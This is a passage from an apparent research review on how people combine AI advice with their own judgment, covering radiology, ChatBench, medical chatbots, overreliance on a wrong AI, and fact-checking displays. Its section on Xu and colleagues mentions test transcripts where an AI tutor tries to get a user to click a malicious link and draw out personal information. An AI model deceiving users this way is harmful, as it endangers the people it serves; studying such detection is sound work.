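The best arrangement would be very different if radiologists reasoned perfectly. The AI would decide alone only when its prediction was enough to determine the decision, and radiologists would see its prediction in every other case. Even if a missed condition cost $10,000, the AI could decide 21% of cases alone, because a perfect reasoner would make the same decisions. The argument for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on the two errors, and training that corrected both would weaken it.

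The savings are also harder to achieve than the calculation suggests, because it covers only one condition at a time. Radiologists check an X-ray for everything in one reading, so letting the AI decide about airspace opacity saves little time if someone still has to examine the same image for a broken rib. The calculation also assumes that radiologists would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might read the remaining cases differently if they knew that the AI had removed the easy ones.

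In their fact-checking study, Agarwal and colleagues also favour automating the cases where the AI is confident and sending the uncertain ones to people, but in that setting they would show people the AI's prediction.

A hospital that wants doctors to read every scan could hide the AI's uncertain predictions from them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that hiding uncertain predictions reduces the harm from following wrong advice but increases missed cases. That could be a bad tradeoff when a missed disease is much worse than a false alarm.

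### Radiologists using AI in a hospital

The experiment used scans from past patients, so the radiologists' decisions didn't affect anyone's care. The radiologists were about as accurate as the Stanford staff who had originally read the scans, which suggests that they took the experiment seriously. But they used the AI only briefly, whereas hospital radiologists may use the same tool for years.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) follows 389 radiologists at a large hospital system that phased in an AI between 2019 and 2022. The AI checks scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The records cover 117,063 scans over twelve years. Radiologists agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it reported no clot, but on only 84% of those where it reported one. In the first year they rejected 30% of the clots it reported, and that share later fell.

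The high rejection rate looks like underweighting of the AI's advice, but it could also reflect good judgment. Most scans of this kind show no clot, so an AI's "no clot" is usually right, while its positive findings are wrong more often. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned when the AI was right, or because they became less willing to question it.

To separate these explanations, researchers need to know which rejected findings were real clots, and to compare these patients with similar ones whose radiologists had no AI. The staged introduction could provide that comparison, and the researchers are using it to estimate the AI's effect. So far, the hospital records show that radiologists' readiness to accept an AI's findings can change a great deal with experience, so the weight of 0.26 may not be permanent.

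## People answering questions with a chatbot

The radiologists saw the AI's prediction next to each X-ray, but people who use a chatbot have to ask for its advice. If they word the question badly, they may not get a right answer that the model would otherwise have given. The reply usually comes with an explanation, and users can question it or ask again.

### Test questions turned into conversations

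In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much of a model's accuracy remains when people use it through conversation. They used 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a standard test for language models. In the main experiment, 650 online workers answered a few questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker one. Some workers went straight to the chatbot, while others first answered each question themselves. All had to send at least one message, could not paste in the question, and earned 10 cents for each right answer. Including two pilot studies, the data set contains 7,336 conversations.

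The researchers also gave each model every full question 50 times and let it answer in its own words. In the columns for assisted users, the first figure is for people who went straight to the chatbot, and the second is for people who answered before using it. The averages weight each subject equally.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | Its users alone | Users with GPT-4o | Llama alone | Its users alone | Users with Llama |
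|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99% | 78% | 92%, 90% | 88% | 81% | 86%, 90% |
| High-school maths | 85% | 41% | 70%, 73% | 64% | 45% | 62%, 64% |
| College maths | 73% | 28% | 52%, 52% | 41% | 40% | 46%, 48% |
| Physics | 97% | 55% | 84%, 84% | 62% | 46% | 67%, 73% |
| Moral scenarios | 72% | 73% | 79%, 78% | 49% | 79% | 72%, 74% |
| Average | 85% | 55% | 75%, 75% | 61% | 58% | 67%, 70% |

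GPT-4o was about 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. Its users were 9 points more accurate than Llama's users if they went straight to the chatbot, and 5 points more accurate if they first answered on their own. By that measure, the gap between the users was between a fifth and a little over a third of the gap between the models.

This understates the benefit somewhat, because Llama's users happened to be 3 points more accurate on their own. GPT-4o raised its users' accuracy by about 20 points and Llama by 8 or 12, so the difference in gains was a third to a half of GPT-4o's lead over Llama in accuracy. Each ten points of extra model accuracy added about 4 or 5 points to the gain, compared with the 2.4 calculated from the ten data sets.

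In mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o did much better than people alone but clearly worse than GPT-4o alone. With Llama, the shortfall relative to the model mostly disappeared. In physics, people with Llama scored higher than either people or Llama alone, although their lead over Llama could be due to chance. On the moral scenarios, where Llama was right only half the time, its users scored far higher than it did. They scored 5 to 7 points lower than people alone, but that difference could also be due to chance.

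The size of the shortfall depends on how researchers test the model. Many standard tests require a single-letter answer. GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school maths questions right under that rule and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. The same users would appear to beat the AI by more than 20 points if researchers compared them with the 49% score.

### Where the right answers went missing

To find out why users fell short, Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which a user got a question wrong with a model's help, even though the model had answered it correctly all 50 times on its own. GPT-4o had more than 300 such conversations. It gave the right answer in only 36% of them, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Most of these users therefore never saw a right answer that they could have rejected.

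In 69% of these conversations, the user's first question was not a close restatement of the original. Users often asked a related question that left out something essential. For example, one of the maths problems asks for the chance that two marbles drawn without replacement from a bag of four red and six blue are the same colour. The answer is about 47%. A user who forgot to mention that the first marble stays out could get 52%, which is the correct answer if the first marble is put back.

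These percentages are approximate because another copy of GPT-4o classified the conversations. The ban on pasting probably also increased the losses. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that people with a real problem usually have it in their heads and have no text to paste.

Talking with users sometimes helped the model, too. Users reached the right answer to some questions that a model almost never got right alone, and in nearly half of those conversations the model had supplied the answer. Among people who answered before consulting the chatbot, its help corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

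### Medical advice for the public

Leaving out a detail can matter much more when the question is about symptoms. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

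Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, and collected 600 responses from each group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

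| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer named one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the best action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

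People with chatbots chose the best action about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

The first of the two losses in the table came from the exchange between user and model, which lowered the share of cases in which the model named a relevant condition from about 95% to 69%. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

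Accuracy fell a second time when users wrote their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which about 39% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking relevant suggestions. Listing fewer conditions also gave them fewer chances to include a relevant one. Someone who kept three in every five suggestions at random would have named a relevant condition in a little over 40% of cases, which accounts for most of the drop from 69%.

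Better medical knowledge would not have prevented either loss, since the models already recognised the conditions when they had the whole scenario. All three models date from 2024. Newer chatbots may be better at asking about missing symptoms, which would reduce the first loss. To reduce the second, a chatbot would also have to make clear which of its suggestions matters most. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much they have improved in each respect.

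Tests without human participants did not reliably predict how well people would do with a chatbot. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using it for that scenario gave the right answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted where people would struggle.

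### Capability, overlap and trust

The effect of AI advice depends on how people combine it with what they already know. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, extend the double-counting idea from the radiology research into a model that predicts when a person should work with an AI, without it, or not at all. The prediction depends on how capable the AI is, how much of its evidence the person already has (overlap), and how much weight the person gives its advice (trust).

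Suppose the person ignores the overlap. They add up the evidence for each answer as

$$\ell_H + \beta\,\ell_A$$

and choose whichever answer the total favours. Here $\ell_H$ is the log odds from their own evidence, $\ell_A$ is the log odds from the AI's, and $\beta$ is trust, which equals 1 if they apply no discount to the AI. Let $\tau_H$ and $\tau_A$ be the strength of the person's evidence and the AI's, scaled so that each alone is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{\tau/2})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If a share $\lambda$ of the AI's evidence is already known to the person, the AI makes them less accurate whenever

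$$\frac{\tau_A}{\tau_H} < \frac{\beta + 2\lambda - 2}{\beta}$$

The right side is positive only if $\lambda$ exceeds $1-\beta/2$, so someone who fully trusts the AI can be harmed only if more than half of its evidence is old news. A second formula gives the point above which the AI does better alone. For a person who is right 70% of the time unaided, the thresholds are:

| Overlap | Trust | AI lowers the person's accuracy if it is right less than | AI alone does better if it is right more than |
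|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.285 | never | 76% |
| 10% | 1 | never | 90% |
| 50% | 0.285 | never | 72% |
| 50% | 1 | never | 75% |
| 90% | 0.285 | 61% | 70% |
| 90% | 1 | 68% | 71% |

Working together is best between the two thresholds, and this range shrinks as overlap grows, as in Amin and colleagues' theory. More trust helps people use a good AI but exposes them to more harm from a weak, redundant one.

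In the model, improving the AI can also make the person less accurate. With 90% overlap and full trust, the person's accuracy falls from 70% to about 69% as a useless AI improves to being right 61% of the time, then rises again as the AI improves further. The drop is unlikely to matter much in practice, because it is under one point and happens only when the AI is worse than the person.

Kong and colleagues estimated trust from 2,199 ChatBench answers in which the person had answered first and the AI had then recommended a definite option. Trust was 0.285, close to the radiologists' 0.26, meaning that people gave the AI's advice a little over a quarter of the proper weight. Overlap was low, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. People did not completely ignore the overlap, but the data could not show how well they allowed for it.

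People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% even with so little trust in the AI. This is possible partly because the researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often it got that particular question right over as many as 50 attempts. Users saw only one conversation, so they could not know that the model was right every time on one question and half the time on another. Even a sensible user would therefore have given its answers less than full weight. The estimate of a quarter is low partly because users lacked this information.

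People using GPT-4o were 85.1% accurate, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. When its recommendation differed from their first answer, they followed it 70% of the time. Kong and colleagues simulated a policy that chose when to follow the model based on the person's stated confidence and the model's record on each question. The policy followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy by 2.6 points, to 87.7%. With Llama, the same kind of policy did 1.4 points worse than the real users, who could read the model's reasoning and apparently noticed some of its mistakes.

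The gain from correcting trust is small partly because Kong and colleagues' sample leaves out conversations without a definite recommendation. In ChatBench, with subjects weighted by their number of conversations, GPT-4o alone scores about 89% and its answer-first users about 79%, a shortfall of 9 points. In Kong and colleagues' sample, the shortfall is only 3 points. The two samples are not strictly comparable, because conversations that end in a definite answer may involve easier questions or more careful users. Still, users seem to have lost more by failing to get a clear answer from GPT-4o than by distrusting the answers they got.

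### Questions chosen because the AI gets them wrong

People can also accept far too much advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people and six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always make up a wrong answer. Participants could always say they didn't know.

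In the first four experiments, people with access to the AI could choose whether to ask it, but in the last experiment its answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | Money at stake | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
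|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When no money was at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when people had the AI, pooled across the experiments that measured it. This means people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. If they had only filled gaps in their knowledge with bad guesses, the number of right answers would not have changed. Experiment 2 also asked about confidence, which rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

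Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked the AI about fewer questions (4.5 of the six in experiment 3, down from 5.3), and the share of their answers that were right when the AI was available rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. Some may have looked up answers elsewhere, but the researchers did not record this. In experiments 3 and 4, people with the AI said "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than people without it.

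That restraint would have saved people money. In experiment 3, people without the AI lost about half a cent per question on average, while those with it lost about 6 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of incentives on saying "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. The AI was indeed unreliable on these questions, but the participants had no way of knowing that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. If they thought a chatbot was usually right about films, they had good reason to answer after asking it. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of the same questions right, although all of those tested failed on the hardest one.

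The experiments can't show whether having an AI makes people more or less accurate overall, because they measure how much accuracy people lose on questions the AI gets wrong but not how much they gain on questions it gets right. The net effect depends on how common each kind of question is. Suppose people lose 18 points on the first kind, as they did here, and gain 40 on the second. The AI would then lower their overall accuracy only if it was wrong on more than about 69% of the questions. The 40 is a guess, since these experiments couldn't measure that gain.

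Saying "I don't know" to a colleague or a customer prompts somebody to look further, but people who got a wrong answer from an AI rarely said it. Marcoccia and colleagues have not tested whether this also happens when the AI is usually right. If it does, the AI's remaining errors would reach other people as confident answers.

### Why people reject good advice and accept bad advice

ChatBench users followed GPT-4o too little, and the film participants followed their AI far too much. Both groups may have been about equally willing to accept advice, but GPT-4o's contrary advice was mostly right, while the film AI's was nearly all wrong. People with GPT-4o accepted 70% of the recommendations that contradicted them. If the film participants had given up 70% of their right answers for the AI's wrong ones, their accuracy would have fallen from 27.5% to about 8%, close to the 9.2% that Marcoccia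 and colleagues measured.

People would avoid both mistakes if they could tell which situation they were in, and their own knowledge affects whether they can. ChatBench users were more accurate on questions they felt more confident about, so their confidence gave them some idea of when they needed help. In the pilots, most people found the college maths questions too hard and tended to accept the chatbot's first answer without much discussion. Few people remember what vehicle a minor film character drives, and those who do may not trust their memory.

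As with the noisy photographs, it also helps if the answer is easy to check. ChatBench users may have caught more of Llama's mistakes because they could spot wrong steps in its solutions. A made-up hairstyle in a film has no such steps, so people can check it only by finding the scene. The medical participants had a similar problem with a list of plausible conditions.

When people can't check an answer, they may judge it by how convincing it sounds. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles, saw GPT's classification with an explanation, and could then change their answers. Their confidence rose from 5.3 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale, and it rose whether the AI was right or wrong. The explanation's persuasiveness seemed to matter more than whether the classification matched the reference label. A participant in Bean and colleagues' study justified a choice by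 saying the AI had "seemed pretty confident".

Seeing an AI make mistakes helps people judge how much to rely on it, though perhaps less than it should. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on a new diagram, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively. If the AI's chance of success matched what people had seen, that chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids fell by 6 cents from the first group to the last, while the AI's value fell by 20. However, participants had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so those who had seen a good AI may have had reason to bid less than 45 cents.

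Film participants with access to the AI could consult it before committing to an answer, while everyone in Kong and colleagues' sample had just given one. Committing to an answer first may make people resist both good and bad advice, as it seemed to with the veterinary radiologists. ChatBench allows a direct comparison because it randomly assigned whether people answered first. Answering first made no difference to average accuracy with GPT-4o. With Llama, whose advice was worse, people who answered first were about 3 points more accurate. That fits the explanation, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

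## Fact-checking: what to show reviewers and which cases to send them

Many of the chatbot users who made mistakes had no easy way to check what they were told. Fact-checkers can look a claim up, and an AI can do some of the searching for them. An organisation that employs fact-checkers has to decide how much of the AI's work to show them and which claims they need to see.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied what to show reviewers and which cases to send them. Developers train and test AI models partly on people's ratings, so they need to know how well people can check what a model writes. Raters judged the accuracy of 1,918 individual sentences from replies that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as the right answer.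 The raters were online workers not selected for skill at fact-checking.

The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained to work in steps. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotes, explained what they showed about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of runs that gave that verdict, so it ranged from 50% to 100%.

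### Splitting the sentences by confidence

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual raters without help were right on 75.1%. But as the AI's confidence fell, its accuracy fell faster than people's. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. When people decided those 280 and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. This arrangement needs people only for the uncertain cases, whereas tie-breaking requires a person to judge every case.

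People were 10.8 points better on the 280 sentences, but these are 14.6% of the total, so the overall gain is only 1.6 points. The AI made about 236 errors, about 111 of them on these sentences. The other 125 were on sentences that no person would see. A higher threshold would send more of those sentences to people, but above a confidence of about 74% the extra human decisions would eliminate the gain.

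Jain and colleagues picked the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so 89.3% is probably slightly too high. But the same threshold gave 90.3% in a later round with new ratings, so the gain is unlikely to be pure luck. Part of the gain comes from asking several people about each sentence. Single unaided raters in a second round were right on 67.3% of the 280 sentences, and at that accuracy the total would be only about 88.7%.

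### What to show with an uncertain sentence

In that second round, ten groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of the AI's work, along with warnings that it could be misleading. Where the table has words instead of figures, the words describe a statistical comparison with raters who had no help.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 |
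|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | no clear change | no clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The above with reasoning | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict only | higher | no clear change | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | lower | no clear change |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
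| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | lower | no clear change |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points of accuracy where the AI was right and lost about 16 where it was wrong, mostly because they became more likely to agree with it. Raters who saw only search results and quotes gained 8 points where the AI was right and lost nothing where it was wrong. They had no AI verdict to follow, so they could only use the quotes to reach their own. The quotes may also have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them.

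At these rates, showing the reasoning and verdict would beat showing quotes alone only if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the sentences people saw. The AI easily exceeds that on the full set, and Jain and colleagues found that some of the other displays worked better than quotes on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI does better without a person on those sentences, so the cases where a verdict helps reviewers most don't need review.

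The evidence against showing reviewers a verdict with reasoning is stronger than the evidence for showing them quotes. Verdicts with reasoning lowered accuracy on cases the AI got wrong, and the drop was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). Quotes raised overall accuracy by 6 points (p = 0.023), but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group, so luck could explain the gain. A verdict alone also lowered accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong, but that drop was not quite statistically significant.

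Later rounds give more reason to doubt that quotes help. In a follow-up, 264 people rated the 280 uncertain sentences with quotes shown, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of them. That would raise overall accuracy to 91.3%, which Jain and colleagues compare with 89.3% in the first round. But the follow-up was open to people who had already practised in earlier rounds. When the researchers later tested practised raters with and without quotes at the same time, overall accuracy was 90.5% with quotes and 90.3% without. Practice probably explains much of the earlier 2-point difference, as Jain and colleagues suggest it might.

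Practice also made the fullest display harmful overall. On the 280 sentences, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time with no help and 70.0% when they saw everything, including the verdict and confidence. They had become better at judging the sentences themselves, so when they followed a wrong verdict, they were more likely to be giving up a correct answer of their own.

Raters did not seem to follow bad verdicts to save time, since every group with help spent longer on each sentence than the group without. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy. Among raters without help, those offered the bonus did better on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1%, against 61.4% without the bonus). But raters who were offered the bonus and saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than raters with no help.

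### Why gains vanish where people are most needed

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods work outside fact-checking. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including questions about graduate-level science, long stories, facts that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving its user. More than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small version of OpenAI's GPT-5, answered the questions.

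The researchers dropped one source whose questions the model answered almost perfectly and used 40% of the remaining questions to choose confidence thresholds. On the other 952, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer was right 49.9% of the time. Sending people the questions on which the model was less confident raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which the study had almost no chance of distinguishing from zero.

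A much bigger gain was possible. People were right and the model was wrong on 8.9% of all the questions, so knowing in advance which questions to give people could have raised accuracy to 77.8%. The model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were, and on the deception transcripts it was no better than chance at separating the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Splitting questions between people and the model helped most on the factual search questions, where it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That 1.6-point gain matches the one Jain and colleagues found, but it amounts to only three questions.

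Xu and colleagues also tried giving people help on the questions where the model was least confident. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the 122 test questions of this kind, the results were:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| People without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| People who saw two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
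| Difference | +17.4 points | +5.3 points (p = 0.21) |

Overall, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, so people had roughly drawn level with it.

Most of the gain came from questions that the model would have answered correctly by itself. An organisation that can use the model's answers directly gains nothing from people learning to agree with them. It needs people for the 76 questions that the model got wrong, where they have to reject a plausible suggestion and find a better answer. Without help, people got fewer than one in five of these questions right.

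When the model was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time and were right in 22% of those cases, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct. Those who rejected the suggestions were right 29% of the time. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but the wrong advice doesn't seem to have done much harm, because people's accuracy on these questions did not fall. Wrong advice could do more harm to Gemini's raters. They could judge 61.5% of the AI's errors correctly without help, so a wrong verdict from the AI often replaced a right answer.

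The other form of help broke each question into about nine smaller ones, asked people only about those on which the model was unsure, and then combined all the answers. This worked for some factual questions, where people could look up each part. It failed on all 17 deception transcripts in the test. When a model decides which parts of a problem people see, it can leave out the part that most needs a person. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link, and the model broke the conversation into ten questions about gardening, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

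Sorting cases by type might work better than sorting them by confidence. In the tutoring transcripts, people caught attempts to draw personal information out of the user, while the model caught suspicious links. On the factual questions, people corrected the model when a single search could answer the question, and the model did better when several facts had to be combined. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so the patterns still need to be tested on new cases. The participants were not specialists, and experts would probably correct more of the model's mistakes on the science questions.

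### Arguments for both answers

One way to make people question a model's answer is to show them the case against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people and a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of the questions. Each question had two possible answers and required specialist knowledge that participants probably lacked. Participants knew that the model was usually, but not always, right. They estimated the probability of each answer, talked freely with the model, and then gave new estimates. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

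Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. If a model is right three times out of four, a 3-point loss on the questions it gets right would, for example, cancel a 9-point gain on those it gets wrong. Showing both arguments could still be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

In one condition, Gemini's raters also saw arguments for both sides. This made no clear difference, either when the AI was right or when it was wrong. The raters may have ignored the arguments. The two outputs together were twice as long as the next longest display, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue for a side.

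In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from the same model and let them research the claims online. One group also got guidance from the model on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong, and the guidance didn't help overall.

This seems to conflict with the finding that search results and quotes can help. One possible reason is that these participants had read the model's full argument for its answer before searching, so they may have looked for evidence to support it. The raters who did best with Gemini's quotes saw a sentence to check but not the AI's opinion of it.

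The same paper re-examines a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual knowledge questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. (People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern.) If that is how people beat the model, their advantage will shrink as models learn more of what people know, and the experiment shows little about whether people can spot a bad argument.

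### Estimating which cases to automate

The fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, separate from their radiology experiment, offers a general method for dividing cases between people and AI. The first step is to show people the AI's confidence on many cases and measure how accurate the people are at each confidence level. The AI then decides the cases on which it is more accurate alone than people who see its confidence.

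Suppose an AI is 95% confident about 500 statements and 60% confident about another 500, and that its confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the AI is right:

| AI's confidence | AI alone | People who see the AI's confidence | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 90% | the AI |
| 60% | 60% | 72% | people |

People alone would get 810 of the 1,000 statements right, and the AI alone would get 775. If the AI decided the first 500 and people decided the rest, together they would get 835 right, with half the human work. So people should hand over half the cases in this example, even though they are more accurate than the AI overall.

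In the paper's notation, $x$ is the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and $V(x)$ is the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see $x$. The AI alone is right with probability $\max(x, 1-x)$, so it should decide whenever

$$\max(x, 1-x) > V(x)$$

The same curve can predict how accurate people would be with displays that nobody has tried. Suppose the AI gives half of a set of statements a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance, but tells people only that each has a 70% chance. The method assumes that people would then be as accurate as they are on statements the AI really puts at 70%, so their predicted accuracy is $V(0.7)$. If they saw the exact probabilities, their predicted accuracy would be the average of $V(0.5)$ and $V(0.9)$. When the curve is convex, meaning that it bends upwards towards the ends, that average is at least as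 high as $V(0.7)$, and it is best to show the exact probabilities. If people stopped making an effort whenever the AI sounded confident, the curve could dip at the ends, and a vaguer signal might be better.

The assumption can fail if people and the AI have the same information. Suppose the AI reports 50% for a mixture of statements that this information shows to be true and statements that it shows to be false. A person with the same information will judge them all correctly. If the AI instead reports 50% because the information doesn't settle whether the statements are true, the person can only guess, so accuracy is much lower even though the message is the same. The method is therefore riskier for tasks like radiology, where the doctor and the AI look at the same image. It also assumes that the wording of the message makes no difference.

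Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements based on Wikipedia, 65% of which were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while people could search the web. Within the true statements, and within the false ones, people's judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's, so overlap was a minor problem. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements, seeing the AI's probability for every one. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy.

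People were right on 73.5% of the statements and the AI on 73.3%, but they were right on different ones. When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a 50% chance. But people's accuracy, plotted against the AI's probability, formed a roughly convex curve, so the drop in effort was no reason to hide the exact probability or make it vaguer.

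From this curve, the researchers predicted how accurate five arrangements would be:

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | the AI's exact probability | 75.1% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | no probability for the individual case | 74.8% |
| People decide everything | the AI's exact probability | 73.5% |
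| People decide everything | one of three levels, like a traffic light | 73.2% |
| People decide everything | no probability for the individual case | 67.3% |

They then tested all five on new participants in September 2024. Every result was within 1.6 points of its prediction, and no difference was significant at the 1% level. Showing people the AI's probability helped them a lot when they had to decide every case, and showing it as one of three levels worked about as well as showing the exact figure. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability on the rest made no detectable difference.

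An error of 1.6 points is small, but so are most of the differences between the arrangements. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about was predicted to add 1.6 points to the best arrangement in which people decide everything. The method seems good at ruling out poor arrangements, but less reliable for choosing between two good ones. Some of the official answers were also wrong or doubtful. When the researchers checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with three of the answers and could not settle three more.

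As in the lie-detection experiment, people followed good advice too little mainly because they overrated their own judgment. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave the AI's probability about the right weight but trusted their own evidence too much. By contrast, their main estimate for the radiologists was that they gave the AI too little weight.

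The researchers also used the curve to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. They estimated that the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This assumes that people would do as well on the new model's uncertain cases as they did on GPT-4o's. But GPT-4o was often unsure about facts that a quick web search could settle. A model that can search the web would resolve many of those, and the statements it was still unsure about would probably be harder for people too.

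## Checking emissions figures: when rejecting a suggestion costs extra work

The fact-checking studies varied what reviewers saw and which cases they received. The form reviewers fill in can also matter, because many forms require more work to reject a suggestion than to accept it. For example, a loan officer who overrides an AI's recommendation may have to write a justification. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of this extra work on 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The final version was published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026.

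### Ten tables and eight versions of the task

The participants were paid online workers in the United States. On each screen, they saw a table and a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the figure was correct. Scope 1 means a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 means emissions from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 means other emissions along its supply chain. The screen also listed rules for a valid figure, for example that it must cover the whole company.

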